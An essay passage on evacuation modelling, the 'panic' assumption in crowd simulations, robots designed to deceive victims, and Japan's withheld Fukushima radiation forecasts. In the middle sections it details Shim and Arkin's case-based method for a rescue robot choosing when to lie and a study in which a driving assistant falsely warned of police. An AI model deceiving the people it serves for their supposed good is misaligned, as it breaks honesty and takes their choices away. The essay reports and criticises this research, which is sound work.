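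The 2000 paper also describes how a jam might set off a panic. People who are held up become impatient and try to go faster, which slows the flow through the door further and makes them even more impatient. The physicists therefore recommended wide exits and no opposing streams of people. They also suggested placing columns off-centre in front of exits, though later experiments have disagreed about whether this helps. Architects and event planners can follow this advice without deceiving or overruling the crowd.

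### The panic parameter

The psychology enters with a different simulation, in which 90 people try to leave a smoky room by two doors that they cannot see. Each person's desired direction is

e⁰ = N[(1 − p)e + p⟨e⁰⟩]

where e is the direction she has picked for herself, ⟨e⁰⟩ is the average direction of the neighbours within a few metres, and N rescales the result to a length of one. The number p, between 0 and 1, is the panic parameter. Suppose she wants to go east and all her neighbours are heading north. With p at 0.2 she turns 14 degrees towards them, with p at 0.5 she goes north-east, and with p at 0.8 she turns 76 degrees and is nearly following them.

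Helbing and colleagues counted how many people got out within 30 seconds. When p was low, everyone searched alone and found a door only by accident. When p was high, the crowd moved together and tended to jam at one door while the other was hardly used. The number who escaped was highest at a value of p in between, because some people searched and found the doors while others followed.

"Panic parameter" is an odd name for p, which measures how much weight a person gives to other people's choices. Someone who cannot see the exit has good reason to give those choices some weight. In the simulation, a moderate value of p saves lives, whereas the best value should be zero if p measured the loss of reason.

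The physicists had no observations from which to set p. They wrote that they could find no suitable data on escape panics to test the model quantitatively, and asked others to supply some. They calibrated the walking speeds and the flow through doors to measurements of ordinary pedestrians, but this doesn't confirm the rule about copying. The jam at one door doesn't confirm it either, because they built the copying into the model.

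### Whether following others is irrational

Aguirre attributes the statement that herding is "in some sense, irrational" to the 2000 paper, but those words come from *Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics* (2013), a later survey by Helbing and Anders Johansson. The word "irrational" does not appear in the 2000 paper. Despite that phrase, the survey describes most evacuations as fairly smooth and orderly, calls the term "panic" controversial, and sets aside the question of whether panic occurs. Helbing and Johansson also deny assuming that people in emergencies behave asocially. Yet they list "blind actionism" among the typical features of escape panic and repeat the theory that people in a panic hand control of their actions to others.

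They call herding irrational because it often ends badly, in overcrowding and slower escape. But a bad result for the crowd does not show that any member reasoned badly. People in smoke who follow the only neighbours they can see may each be making the best choice available, even if together they block a door.

Wang makes a related argument from the model's equations. He takes panic to mean a terror that prevents reasoning, and finds none in the equations, which he says describe "a kind of rational mechanics". A person in the model has a goal, compares it with her situation and acts to close the gap. Wang proposes calling that gap stress. The driving force then represents time pressure, and the repulsion discomfort at having strangers too close.

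This works well for the forces but less well for the panic parameter. On herding, Wang accepts that severe time pressure weakens logical thinking and so makes people more inclined to follow others, which restores much of what he had removed. Aguirre doubts this assumption because evidence from disasters contradicts the idea that strong emotion shuts down reasoning.

The physicists' sources also supported their claims less well than they seemed to. Haghani and Ronchi checked several of the 20 references. The physicists based their statement that fires sometimes trigger panic partly on an article by Keating called *The myth of panic*. They also stated that stampedes can arise from a rush for seats, citing Norris Johnson's study of a fatal crush before a rock concert. Johnson found that panic had not caused the deaths and that most of the competition came from people trying to get out of the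 crush.

Haghani and Ronchi's third example is less convincing. They could not find the 1957 article by Quarantelli that the physicists cite, so they judged its contents from a paper he wrote in 2001. By then he had changed his mind about panic, so the 1957 article may have supported the physicists better than his later work does.

More recently, 65 contributors from several disciplines tried to agree on the field's vocabulary in *Glossary for Research on Human Crowd Dynamics* (Adrian, Amos and colleagues, 2025). They distinguish non-rational from irrational behaviour. People behave non-rationally when they decide quickly, on poor information and without knowing all their options, for example by leaving through a door they know when an emergency exit is closer. The contributors describe this as common in emergencies. Irrational behaviour is impulsive, driven by emotion and unhelpful even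 from the person's own point of view, and they describe it as very rarely observed.

The distinction matters for machines because better information can correct a non-rational choice but may not change an irrational one. But the glossary also classes doing nothing in the face of danger as irrational. People often do nothing for some time after an alarm, so by that definition irrational behaviour would not be rare. The definition fits someone who freezes in front of flames much better than someone who hears an alarm and keeps working.

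### Experiments on following the crowd

For years, much of the experimental evidence for herding came from ants. In 2005 Altshuler and colleagues put ants in a chamber with two identical exits. Undisturbed ants used both about equally, but when the researchers injected a repellent, most crowded through one. The team suggested that people escaping in a panic could behave similarly. Chung and Lin later got a similar result using heat, and found that the imbalance grew as the temperature rose.

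Haghani and Sarvi (2019), in *'Herding' in direction choice-making during collective escape of crowds*, tested herding in an experiment with 117 staff and students. In March 2017, they brought the participants to a basketball court at the University of Melbourne and had them escape from a set of temporary spaces. At particular points, each participant had to choose between physically symmetrical directions, which differed mainly in how many other people had gone each way. To create urgency, the researchers split the participants into two teams and offered a reward based on how quickly they got out. The low-urgency runs had no such competition. The researchers then took each person's choices from video and fitted a statistical model to them.

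People tended to avoid the direction that most others had taken, and the larger the majority, the less likely they were to join it. Urgency did not weaken this tendency and in some situations strengthened it, as did having more people nearby. This is presumably because a crowd in front of an exit means a wait, which people in a hurry have more reason to avoid.

Haghani and Sarvi limit this finding to situations without substantial uncertainty. In an earlier experiment, they also found that people avoided the more popular direction unless they lacked clear information about the options, in which case other people's choices could make a direction more attractive. Aguirre, by contrast, reports that people move away from the majority even under uncertainty.

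The condition limits what the experiment can show about the 2000 model. The simulated crowd was in a smoke-filled room with invisible doors, an extremely uncertain situation. The Melbourne results are strong evidence against the general claim that stress makes people follow the majority, but they don't show that people in smoke would refuse to follow. A reward also puts much less pressure on people than mortal danger does, and the participants, who were colleagues on a basketball court, had no children to look for.

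Other studies have found that people often follow others. *Determining social mechanisms for sequential decision-making in a virtual pedestrian route choice* (2025) reports a virtual experiment in which participants chose a route after seeing what earlier people had chosen. Participants most often followed the majority, and there was little sign that they gave more weight to recent choices. Their accounts of how they had decided matched their behaviour on average, which is evidence against the idea that people who follow a crowd have stopped thinking.

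People also commonly follow one another when nothing is wrong. In *Why we follow strangers in a crowd*, Ziqi Wang describes research on 100,000 rail passengers in which people on their own tended to go the way the passenger in front had just gone. If passengers do this on an ordinary day, the same behaviour in an evacuation is poor evidence of panic.

Lygizou, Zervas and colleagues (2026) summarise a study by Philpot and Levine of security-camera footage from a real emergency, an explosion in an underground train carriage. Passengers were more likely to run if those next to them were running, while distance from the explosion made no clear difference. Most left by the exit furthest from the blast, which could mean that they followed the first movers or wanted to get as far away as possible. Some froze or went back for their belongings. Considerate acts, such as waiting or making room, were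 more common than competitive ones.

In a virtual evacuation by Moussaïd and colleagues, which Aguirre discusses, participants followed their neighbours more when stress was high, but only because the crowd was denser and they had more neighbours to follow. Their individual tendency to imitate had not changed. Footage of everyone moving the same way down a packed corridor would also look like herding, even if nobody had copied anyone.

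A 2019 review by Haghani and colleagues, which Aguirre cites, covered 24 empirical studies and found that whether people copy others depends on the decision they are making. People tend to copy others in deciding when to leave, so they wait longer if their neighbours stay and go sooner if their neighbours go. When choosing an exit, they tend to follow others if few people are about and to avoid the busier exit if many are. Once queues have formed, one person switching queues prompts others to switch, though most people stay where they are, so those who switch are copying a minority. No single value of p could reproduce all of these patterns.

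### How many models assume panic

The 2000 paper is one of the two most cited in its field. By 2023 it had nearly 3,000 citations in the Web of Science and about 6,000 in Google Scholar. It uses the word "panic" 37 times and "herding" 10 times, and Haghani and Ronchi credit it with spreading both words through research on crowds, where they had been uncommon. Citations rose steadily until about 2015, when the trend changed, possibly because researchers were turning from simulation to experiments. These counts show how well known the paper is, but someone who cites it may be using only its equations for bodies at a door, or may be criticizing it, as Haghani and Ronchi do.

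Aguirre comes closer to estimating how many studies assume that panic is irrational. In March 2021 he searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for work on building evacuation and computer simulation. Of the 1,580 documents he found, 401 (about a quarter) included the word "panic". He guesses that probably less than 20 per cent of engineering and computer science studies of building evacuation still make the assumption.

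He warns that a mention of panic does not always mean that the paper assumes irrational behaviour. A paper may mention panic to reject the idea, to report that none occurred in its experiment, or to describe a high walking speed, as in the faster-is-slower simulation. Conversely, a program in which everyone blindly copies their neighbours assumes irrational behaviour even if the paper's summary never mentions panic. The figure of 401 could therefore be too high or too low.

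The guess of 20 per cent is even rougher, because Aguirre does not report having read and classified the papers. If it applied to the 1,580 documents, it would mean up to 316 of them. That number could be almost four fifths of the papers that mention panic, or a small fraction of them.

For their 2019 review of the words "panic", "irrationality" and "herding", Haghani and colleagues took quotations from 101 journal articles that defined the words or judged the ideas behind them. The quotations on panic were about evenly split between support and criticism. Most of those from the physical sciences, chiefly from modelling papers, treated panic as an established fact, while most of those from the social sciences disputed it. All the physical-science quotations on panic dated from 2000 or later.

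Irrationality had far less support. Only a handful of quotations supported it and 26 rejected it, about half of them from the physical sciences. So modellers who write about panic often do not mean that people have lost their reason, which is further evidence that counting mentions overstates the problem. Herding was the most widely accepted of the three ideas, and quotations challenging it appeared only in the last five years or so before the review. However, the reviewers chose articles that discussed the terms, so their figures show how researchers argue about panic but not what share of all models assume it. They also acknowledge that their sorting was partly subjective.

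Some modellers had doubts early on. *Evacuation Dynamics* (2008), a review of evidence and models, calls the concept of panic controversial and says that authors usually leave "herding" undefined. It treats "crowd disaster" as a better term for many events that people blame on panic.

Crowd models also differ in whether simulated people have companions. Templeton, Drury and Philippides (2015), in *From Mindless Masses to Small Groups*, reviewed 140 articles on crowd modelling to find out what they assumed about crowds. Templeton (2021), in *Bringing together knowledge from social psychology and pedestrian modelling*, reports that 52 treated the crowd as a mass of identical people, 31 treated it as a mass of unique individuals, and 57 included small groups. In some of these 57, a group was only one large individual or a leader with followers.

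About 59 per cent of the articles therefore included no groups. This may be a more serious fault than using the word "panic", given how many people at the Station nightclub died after crossing the room to find someone. A model that treats everyone as perfectly rational can still leave out this behaviour. However, the review also covered models of festivals and other gatherings where nobody is escaping, so the proportion for evacuation models alone could be different.

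### What the assumption does to guidance

According to Wang, several widely used evacuation simulators, including FDS+Evac, MassMotion and VisWalk, incorporate the social force model. The model does not require panic, because its driving force, repulsion and friction work without the panic parameter. An engineer can use them to check whether a door is wide enough without assuming anything about how frightened people think.

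Other models adopted this psychology, and some made it cruder. *Dynamics of Panic Pedestrians in Evacuation* (2017) states as fact that escape panic involves "selfish individuals" whose contact quickly leads to herding, stampedes and clogging. The 2000 equations do not include selfishness. Cornes, Frank and Dorso (2018), in *Panic contagion and the evacuation dynamics*, added fear that spreads from person to person like a disease. They examined recordings of real crowds and tried to reproduce them. But a recording from above cannot show whether people who run after seeing others run are catching an emotion or drawing a sensible conclusion.

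Haghani and Sarvi describe a model of metro stations by Hong and colleagues in which a passenger who notices the emergency heads in the same direction as the three nearest people. Haghani and Sarvi also found that some researchers consider a simulation inaccurate if its crowd doesn't herd, a test that a more accurate model could fail.

A sign, app or robot tuned on simulated people will be good at guiding simulated people. Suppose a hall has two equal exits, with 90 people queuing at the left one, 60 at the right, and 50 undecided. If the simulation assumes herding, all 50 will join the longer queue, making it 140. If a control system closes the left exit to newcomers, they will join the right queue instead, making it 110. In the simulation, the closure therefore shortens the longest queue by 30 people.

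If the 50 behave like the participants in Melbourne, they will go right without being told, and the closure will achieve nothing. If they also watch the queues as they walk, about 100 people will end up at each exit, and the closure will make things slightly worse. It also blocks a usable exit in an emergency and may separate people from their families. The herding forecast might well be right in thick smoke, since nobody can see the queues. But people would then be following others because they lack information, and an announcement that the right-hand exit is clear would provide it without closing anything.

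The faster-is-slower result can also lead to bad advice. Haghani and Ronchi object to the lesson people drew from it, that a crowd should stay patient and move slowly through a narrow exit. The flow through a door is greatest at an intermediate density, not at the slowest speed. The simulation also begins with everyone already trying to leave, so it has no bearing on how quickly they should set off. A system that broadcast "stay calm, do not rush" to people still sitting at their desks would apply a finding about pushing to people whose problem is delay. It could instead tell them to leave immediately but not to push at the door.

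Newer models simulate people's psychology in more detail, and they still include panic. Lygizou and colleagues built a crowd whose members differ in personality, forget where exits are, and become more afraid when they are exposed to fire, uncertain or stuck. High fear becomes panic, which impairs their perception and decisions and can lead to falls and trampling. In the simulations, fear and panic made evacuations less efficient and caused injuries. Lygizou and colleagues consider their model more realistic than earlier ones, although they cite evidence that cooperation is widespread even under severe threat. As with the jam at one door, the harm follows from rules the programmers wrote, so the simulations cannot show how much harm panic does in real buildings.

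Their model is a simulation, but its rules have a clear implication for guidance systems. The simulated people start to leave only when they have seen the danger or gathered enough information to be convinced of it, and uncertainty is one source of their fear. Withholding the news would therefore keep them in the building longer and leave them uncertain. Lygizou and colleagues also note that trusted authorities and trained staff may calm a crowd. Even a designer who accepts all the model's assumptions about panic would have a reason to tell people early what is happening, preferably through someone they trust.

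## Rescue robots and driving assistants designed to lie

If frightened people can still reason, a machine should tell them early and plainly what is happening. Some roboticists have instead considered deceiving victims whom a rescuer meets one at a time. Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech designed a rescue robot that would sometimes deceive people for their own good, but they published no test of it in a rescue. In a later experiment, a driving assistant falsely warned people of police ahead while they rushed a friend to hospital in a simulated emergency.

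### From hide-and-seek to rescue

Arkin's research on deception began with robots that deceive for their own advantage. Wagner and Arkin (2009) developed an algorithm that judged deception justified only if two robots' interests conflicted and the deceiver stood to gain. They warned that people may come to see a robot that deceives too often as unreliable. They tested their methods in 20 games of hide-and-seek between two robots. The hiding robot knocked over coloured markers on the way to one hiding place and then went to another, which fooled the seeker in 75 per cent of the games.

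A rescue doesn't fit those conditions, because the robot and the victim share the goal of getting the victim out alive. But when the university announced the results in 2010, in *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*, it named search and rescue as a future use, explaining that a robot might have to deceive "a panicking victim" to calm them or win their cooperation. Victims panic less often than that phrase implies, although someone who refuses to leave without a relative may be just as hard to evacuate.

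Shim and Arkin allowed their rescue robot to use only other-oriented deception, which benefits the person deceived. They took this category from the psychologist Bella DePaulo, who distinguishes it from self-oriented deception, which benefits the deceiver. An earlier model of theirs generated the deceptive actions, and *The Benefits of Robot Deception in Search and Rescue* (2015) addresses when the robot should use them.

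### How the robot chooses

The robot uses case-based reasoning, meaning it looks for the stored case most like the present situation and reuses the action recorded there. Each case contains a description of the victim and the surroundings, an action, and a whole number from −3 to +3 for how much the action benefits or harms the victim.

Each of the robot's actions combines words with a gesture, a facial expression and a distance from the victim. In the truthful action, the robot explains the situation and its manner matches the facts. In a deceptive action, it says something misleading and shows either a false emotion or none.

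The robot measures how similar two situations are by adding up the weights of the features that match and dividing by the total weight. Shim and Arkin give double weight to temperature, which they say firefighters check first, and to the victim's emotion, because the purpose of the deception is to manage emotion. Related emotions count as partial matches. For example, an angry victim is half a match for a frightened one.

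In their worked example, set at a fire, the robot finds a frightened victim who is breathing normally but has an abnormal pulse and heartbeat. It compares this victim with stored case 3, a frightened person whose vital signs were all normal.

| Feature | Weight | Case 3 | The victim | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing (normal: 10 to 30 breaths a minute) | 1 | normal | normal | 1 |
| Pulse (normal: 60 to 100 a minute) | 1 | normal | abnormal | 0 |
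| Heartbeat (normal: 60 to 100 a minute) | 1 | normal | abnormal | 0 |
| Emotion, judged from the voice | 2 | fear | fear | 2 |
| Room temperature (normal: 14 to 32°C) | 2 | normal | normal | 2 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1 | safe | safe | 1 |
| Total | 8 | | | 6 |

The similarity is 6/8, or 0.75. The robot takes the closest cases, discards any whose action did not help, and picks one of the rest at random, with probability proportional to its benefit. A case rated +2 is twice as likely to be picked as one rated +1. If no stored case has a positive rating, the robot tells the truth. In the example, it picks case 3, which pairs a deceptive action with a benefit of +2.

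Before acting, the robot checks a short list of rules that adapt the old action to the new situation. One rule covers victims in an extreme condition, defined as at least two abnormal vital signs out of three. The victim in this example, the paper's only worked example of a lying robot, has two, so the robot tells the truth instead. A human expert then rates the result at +2, the same benefit that the experts had predicted for the lie, and the robot stores it as a new case.

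### When it would actually lie

Shim and Arkin do not discuss how their rule about extreme conditions would affect frightened people. Pulse and heartbeat are nearly the same measurement, so when one is abnormal the other usually is too. A frightened adult's heart can easily beat more than 100 times a minute, particularly after running, so the robot would class many frightened people as in extreme condition and tell them the truth. Another rule requires the truth when the room's temperature and gas levels are both dangerous. The robot would therefore lie mostly to frightened people with steady hearts in fairly safe rooms, who seem to need the lies least.

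The robot stops lying when the vital signs suggest a serious injury. The researchers say human rescuers do the opposite, sometimes hiding how badly a victim is injured.

It is also unclear what the lie in case 3 would be. Shim and Arkin spell out the possible actions for an angry victim in equally safe surroundings. With that victim, a truthful robot looks positive because the news is good. A deceptive robot either looks negative or, in the type of action used in case 3, keeps a blank face and makes no gesture. If the same rules apply to a frightened victim, the robot would withhold reassurance from someone who was safe, and Shim and Arkin do not explain how that would help.

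The gas sensor has a simpler problem. The paper's list of features sets it to 1 when it detects gas, but the rule about dangerous rooms treats 0 as the bad value. A robot built exactly to those definitions would count a gas leak as a good sign. This is probably a slip in an early design, and easy to correct.

The robot also uses only six features, none of which is the reason for the victim's fear, and this fault is harder to correct. A woman afraid for herself and a woman afraid for a missing child would give the same reading and could receive the same lie. The lie might calm the first woman but lead the second to stop telling rescuers where to look.

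### Where the benefits come from

This procedure depends entirely on the benefit scores, which experts assign by predicting how much each action would improve or worsen the victim's state, not by measuring actual victims. The +2 that the expert gives at the end of the example is also an illustration, since no rescue took place.

Six of the ten cases in the robot's initial memory involve deceptive actions, and their average benefit is about −0.8, compared with +0.5 for the four truthful cases. These numbers only illustrate the method, so they aren't evidence in favour of honesty. But they show how much the method depends on the experts' opinion. If the experts had rated case 3 at −2 instead of +2, the robot would have discarded it.

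Shim and Arkin expect the robot to improve with experience, as experts watch what happens to each victim and revise the scores. But an expert who sees someone calm down after a lie cannot tell whether the truth would have calmed them too. The robot also merges remembered cases that have the same action and score. If a lie scored +2 in a hot room and +2 in an otherwise identical cool one, the robot would stop considering temperature when it used the merged case, so two lucky outcomes could make it more likely to lie.

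The paper relies on two studies of human emergencies for evidence that deception helps victims. The first is a 2001 article by the sociologist Jennifer Lois about a volunteer search and rescue group. Shim and Arkin cite it for the claim that rescuers sometimes conceal the truth. The second, by Whalen and Zimmerman in 1998, examines emotion in calls to the American emergency number 911, including "hysteria", which its title puts in quotation marks. They cite it for the claim that a victim's emotional state can seriously affect their safety.

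The two claims are plausible, but they do not show that lying works. Rescuers may conceal things out of kindness, habit or embarrassment, whether or not it makes anyone safer. If a caller is too upset to give an address, a false statement about the danger may not help the dispatcher get it. To show a benefit, researchers would have to compare victims who heard a lie with similar victims who heard the truth, and Shim and Arkin cite no such comparison. They also cite Lois's article for the rule that victims in an extreme condition should hear the truth, so on their own reading it supports both honesty and concealment.

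### The follow-up study

The 2015 paper ends with a plan to test the robot on people. In the study that followed, *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, which was unrelated to rescue, Shim and Arkin (2016) asked 34 people aged 58 to 95 to sort pills into weekly organisers while answering ten memory questions, such as naming the third letter from the end of a spoken list. A small humanoid robot responded to each answer with a happy or a disappointed gesture. Its gestures were honest for half the participants. For the others, once they had made more than two mistakes, it also made the happy gesture after wrong answers, about twice per person.

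The deception did not improve performance. Deceived participants answered an average of 5.33 questions correctly, against 6.6 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But the deceived participants reported less frustration, time pressure and effort. Shim and Arkin take this to mean that the false praise made people more engaged, but people who believe they are doing well may also try less hard, which could be dangerous in a fire. However, the frustration result had a p-value of 0.044 and was one of six such comparisons, so it would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for making several at once.

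The participants were undecided about whether robots may deceive people. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they gave an average of 3.0 to the statement that a robot should always be honest and 3.24 to the statement that it may hide or misrepresent information if that helps people. Approval rose slightly when the question named a setting, such as search and rescue. But those questions asked about deception "strictly used only to benefit humans", and a designer cannot assume that a lie would benefit a victim.

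Shim's summary of the project, *Robot Deception*, lists four papers, of which the pill study is the latest, and no rescue trial. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi's systematic review of human–robot interaction, *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, found 16 experiments on deceptive robots up to early 2024, with 2,663 participants in all. None involved a rescue, and in most of them people played games, did exercises or watched a robot move or smile.

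### A false warning on the way to hospital

Of the studies in that review, *Lying About Lying* (2023), by Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard, comes closest to an emergency. Participants drove a simulated car after reading that they were taking a friend to hospital and that the friend would die if they took too long. The car's robotic assistant then told them that its sensors had detected police ahead, and advised them to keep to the speed limit because being stopped would delay them. At the end of the drive, participants learned that the warning had been false.

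Twenty people, with an average age of 19, did this in person, and nine of them (45 per cent) kept to the limit. Many said they thought the robot knew more about the situation than they did. Of the 341 who took part online, 31 per cent kept to the limit. The in-person group was so small that the difference between the two groups may be due to chance.

In a version without an assistant, the corresponding figure was 11 per cent. Esposito and colleagues write that 11 per cent of these drivers *exceeded* the limit, but that must be a slip, because they conclude that the false warning held drivers back, and their wording would mean it made people speed much more. With the slip corrected, the warning made about 20 more drivers in every hundred slow down.

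Drivers who wanted to reach the hospital quickly heard the lie that speeding would delay them, and some slowed down. Their decision was reasonable given what they had heard, and most people would do the same if a passenger told them this. Lies of this kind work because people can still think under pressure, so their success is not evidence that people in emergencies are irrational.

The study also doesn't show that a lie was necessary, because it compared a false warning with no assistant at all. An assistant that truthfully pointed out the danger of crashing with a sick passenger might have slowed down just as many people, or hardly any. It also isn't clear that slowing down was good for them. If the friend was about to die, a fast but careful drive might have been the better choice, and the assistant had no more information about that than the driver did. Esposito and colleagues classify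 the lie as neither helpful nor harmful to the person who heard it.

The study mainly tested whether a robot can repair the damage after misleading someone. Participants asked the assistant why it had misled them and received one of five responses: no apology, a bare apology that did not admit to deception, an apology that did, an emotional version of that admission, or an explanation. The explanation was that the assistant had expected the driver to be reckless because of their emotional state. The rescue robot's design relies on the same assumption about frightened people, and the assistant had no evidence that it was true of any particular driver.

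Trust fell in every group, both in person and online. Online, the type of apology made a difference, but accounts of the result conflict. In their review, Esposito and colleagues report that the bare apology left trust lower than the other responses did, while the university's announcement of the study says the bare apology repaired trust best. The announcement is probably right, because the review's table describes a lower *change* in trust, which would fit a smaller fall.

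If so, the finding is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to build such a system. A driver who hears only "I'm sorry" may assume that a sensor failed. The robot then keeps more of her trust by letting her believe another falsehood, and she has no reason to be more careful next time.

The study measured trust with questionnaires and did not test whether drivers heeded a later warning, so the practical harm of the lie is unknown. Even a small loss of trust could cancel the benefit. This would happen if the lie made 20 in 100 drivers slow down once but led two in 100 to ignore each of the next ten true warnings. Other experiments in the review suggest that the loss of trust is real but not always lasting. When a robot gave 37 people bad advice in a memory game, they became less willing to accept its later suggestions. In a reaction game with 24 students, trust fell when a robot referee went from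 honest to deceptive but rose when it went from deceptive to honest.

### Whether a rescuer's lie can be justified

*Ethically Aligned Design*, the guidance on autonomous systems from the IEEE, the international engineers' association, permits some deception. The passage *When, if ever, and under which circumstances, is deception performed by affective systems acceptable?* covers machines that respond to people's emotions or influence them. It contrasts Kantian ethics, in which lying is always wrong, with utilitarian ethics, in which a lie can be right if it increases overall happiness, and its position is closer to the utilitarian view. Deception may be acceptable if it benefits the person deceived and not the machine, as in search and rescue or the care of children and the elderly. The designer must justify the deception, and an outside authority, such as a regulator, should certify the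 justification.

This guidance is voluntary, unlike the European Union's legal ban on certain kinds of manipulative AI. It also has little evidence behind it for rescue. Its further reading is three papers by Shim and Arkin, none of which tested a lie on a victim. An engineer who cites the guidance in support of a deceptive rescue robot would be relying on the same untested idea as those papers.

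Alan Wagner, who worked on the hide-and-seek robots with Arkin, has since written more cautiously about evacuation. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), he argues that a robot may act as an authority figure and demand that people leave, because it is trying to save their lives, but that threatening them is likely unethical. He thinks deceiving people to gain their compliance may be ethical in some situations and unethical in others, and gives the example of first responders who do not mention that a loved one has died.

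Wagner also holds that having no evacuation robot is better than having one that may put people at greater risk, and that developers should show that a robot does no harm before anyone installs it. A rescue robot that lies could not meet this standard today, since nobody has shown how its lies affect victims.

His example does point to the best argument for deception. Suppose a robot meets a man who is about to search the smoke for his wife, as people did for their companions at the Station nightclub, and it has confirmed that she is dead. If it tells him that she is already outside, he may leave and live. Most people would find it hard to condemn a firefighter who told the same lie, and many would want to be told it if they were in the man's place.

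The argument is much weaker if the robot is unsure what has happened to his wife. If she is alive on the third floor and the robot tells him she is outside, he will leave without telling the firefighters where she is, and the lie may kill her. The lie is safest when the robot knows she is dead, but then the truth would also take away his reason to search, though he might not believe it or might go to her anyway. Experiments on deceptive robots have not addressed whether people leave more readily after hearing such news or after hearing a comforting lie.

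It also matters whether a deception changes the person's decision. If the man is already on his way out, a robot that waits until he is in the street to tell him that his wife has died conceals painful news without changing what he does. Telling him that an open staircase is blocked, so that he will use another one, changes his decision. Defenders of benevolent deception often use the first kind of example, but the second kind of deception is more useful to a designer who wants people to comply.

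Lying to get a person's agreement also defeats the purpose of asking. If the robot's story makes her agree to everything, like the person in the fire-door example who approves every closing, the robot might as well not ask. Lying to her is therefore no better than overriding her, and it also risks losing her trust.

Even when a fire leaves no time for explanations, a robot can say something short and true, such as "The left stairs are clear," as quickly as it can lie about the right stairs.

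Another defence is that human rescuers already lie, so robots should be free to lie too. Rogers (2024) takes a related view in *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You*, arguing that people often lie successfully to help one another and that accepted members of society know when to do it. However, a robot's lie is a policy that every robot of that model follows and that the public will eventually find out about, whereas a firefighter's lie is one person's decision about one victim, and usually nobody else hears of it.

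*Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI* (2025) studied displays on the outside of self-driving vehicles that tell other road users what the vehicle intends to do. Participants who had been warned that the display might deceive them gave it lower trust ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether or not it actually deceived them. The researchers say they do not advocate deception, although their model suggests it could be beneficial under certain conditions.

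This complicates the IEEE's plan to certify deceptive machines. If the certificates are public, people will know that rescue robots may lie, and may doubt the honest ones too. A woman who has read about the certificates could hesitate when a robot truthfully tells her that her husband is outside. If the certificates are secret, the public cannot check whether the regulator judged well.

The Queensland University of Technology describes an online survey in which 498 people read stories about three kinds of robot deception. On average, they approved when a robot lied about something other than itself, but not when it hid an ability or pretended to have one. A lie of the first kind was justified if it spared someone's feelings, according to 58 per cent. A rescue robot's lie about a dead relative would be of that kind. Public opinion does not settle whether robots should tell such lies, because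 people who read the story know the truth and can see that the lie is kind, while a victim does not know the truth and cannot judge the lie.

The debate has widened from rescue robots to AI companions and assistants. The IEEE has been developing a recommended practice for systems that imitate empathy, and *When is deception OK* (2024) tries to distinguish when such systems may deceive people and when they never should. A white paper from late 2024, *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad*, acknowledges that people tend to recoil from a deceptive AI partner, but considers a wider range of positions before reaching a conclusion.

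Esposito and colleagues argue that a robot cannot, strictly speaking, deceive anyone, because it is an instrument and its developers are solely responsible for the effects of its deception. This view fits Shim and Arkin's robot, in which experts approve each lie in advance and can be asked to explain it. It fits newer systems less well because, as Rogers points out, a robot that learns social behaviour from people may also learn to lie from them. The IEEE's guidance requires designers to justify each use of deception, but the designer of such a robot may not know it has learned to deceive until it lies to someone.

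## The Fukushima radiation forecasts withheld from the public

Withholding information can deprive people of a choice even if no one lies to them. In March 2011, Japan's computer system for predicting where radiation from a nuclear accident would spread was running within hours of the earthquake and tsunami that crippled the Fukushima Daiichi power station. The public saw none of its output for twelve days and did not see most of it for about seven weeks. Several officials said they had feared a panic, which would make the delay a case of elite panic, but the official inquiries only partly support this explanation.

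### What the system calculated

The System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information, or SPEEDI, combines weather and terrain data with estimates of what a damaged reactor is releasing. Those estimates should have come from the plant through a second computer system, but on 11 March they never arrived. In *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, the government's Investigation Committee traced the failure to a relay device at the plant that had lost power. The device had no backup battery because the connecting cable was found to be too short in November 2010, and TEPCO, the plant's operator, had not finished the job. A battery would have made little difference, since it might have lasted only two hours and the government's data line also failed that afternoon.

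SPEEDI's operators therefore assumed a tiny release of one becquerel per hour and ran a new forecast every hour. If a forecast showed ten times as much radioactive material over one village as over another, that ratio would hold for a real release of any size, provided it happened when and where the forecast assumed. The forecasts could thus show which way the material would drift, but not whether it would be dangerous.

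The forecasts went to the science ministry, the nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission and other bodies. The Investigation Committee found that none of them used the hourly forecasts to discuss evacuation or considered publishing them, because they thought forecasts based on an assumed release revealed nothing about actual doses. A fax of projections reached the prime minister's office early on 12 March. Yukio Edano, the chief cabinet secretary, said nobody passed it to him or to Prime Minister Naoto Kan, according to The Japan Times' *Crisis center kept in dark on SPEEDI data* (2011). Fukushima Prefecture also received forecasts, and its officials deleted some. The governor later apologised and said the crisis had overwhelmed his staff, as The Asahi Shimbun's *Fukushima governor apologizes for radiation forecast fiasco* reports.

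On 15 March reporters pressed the science ministry to release the forecasts. The next day the ministry's senior officials agreed that the Safety Commission should run SPEEDI and publish the results, but the commission did not understand that it had taken over the system. On 23 March the commission published an estimate of past doses, worked out backwards from radiation measurements. On 25 April Edano ordered the release of everything, including the still unpublished hourly forecasts, and the agencies had put it all online by 3 May.

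### Where people went

On 12 March thousands of people from the town of Namie gathered to evacuate. With no guidance from Tokyo, town officials led them north, believing that the winter wind would carry any radiation south. The evacuees spent three nights in the Tsushima district, where children played outside and some parents cooked rice in water from a mountain stream (Onishi and Fackler, 2011, *Japan Held Nuclear Data, Leaving Evacuees in Peril*).

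Onishi and Fackler write that the wind had in fact been blowing directly towards Tsushima, which lies north-west of the plant, and that SPEEDI had been showing this. The hourly forecasts in the Investigation Committee's report are less consistent:

| Time | Predicted direction of drift | What people were doing |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March, 5:00 to 12:00 | Out to sea | Leaving the 10-kilometre zone |
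| 12 March, 15:00 to 19:00 | West, then north-west and north | Leaving the 20-kilometre zone, after an explosion at the plant |
| 12 March, 20:00, to 13 March, 10:00 | Out to sea, except for one hour | Sheltering in Tsushima |
| 15 March, 11:00 to 12:00 | South-west | Leaving Namie for the city of Nihonmatsu, on the mayor's decision |
| 15 March, 13:00, to 16 March, 2:00 | West to north-west | Still leaving Namie and the city of Minamisoma |

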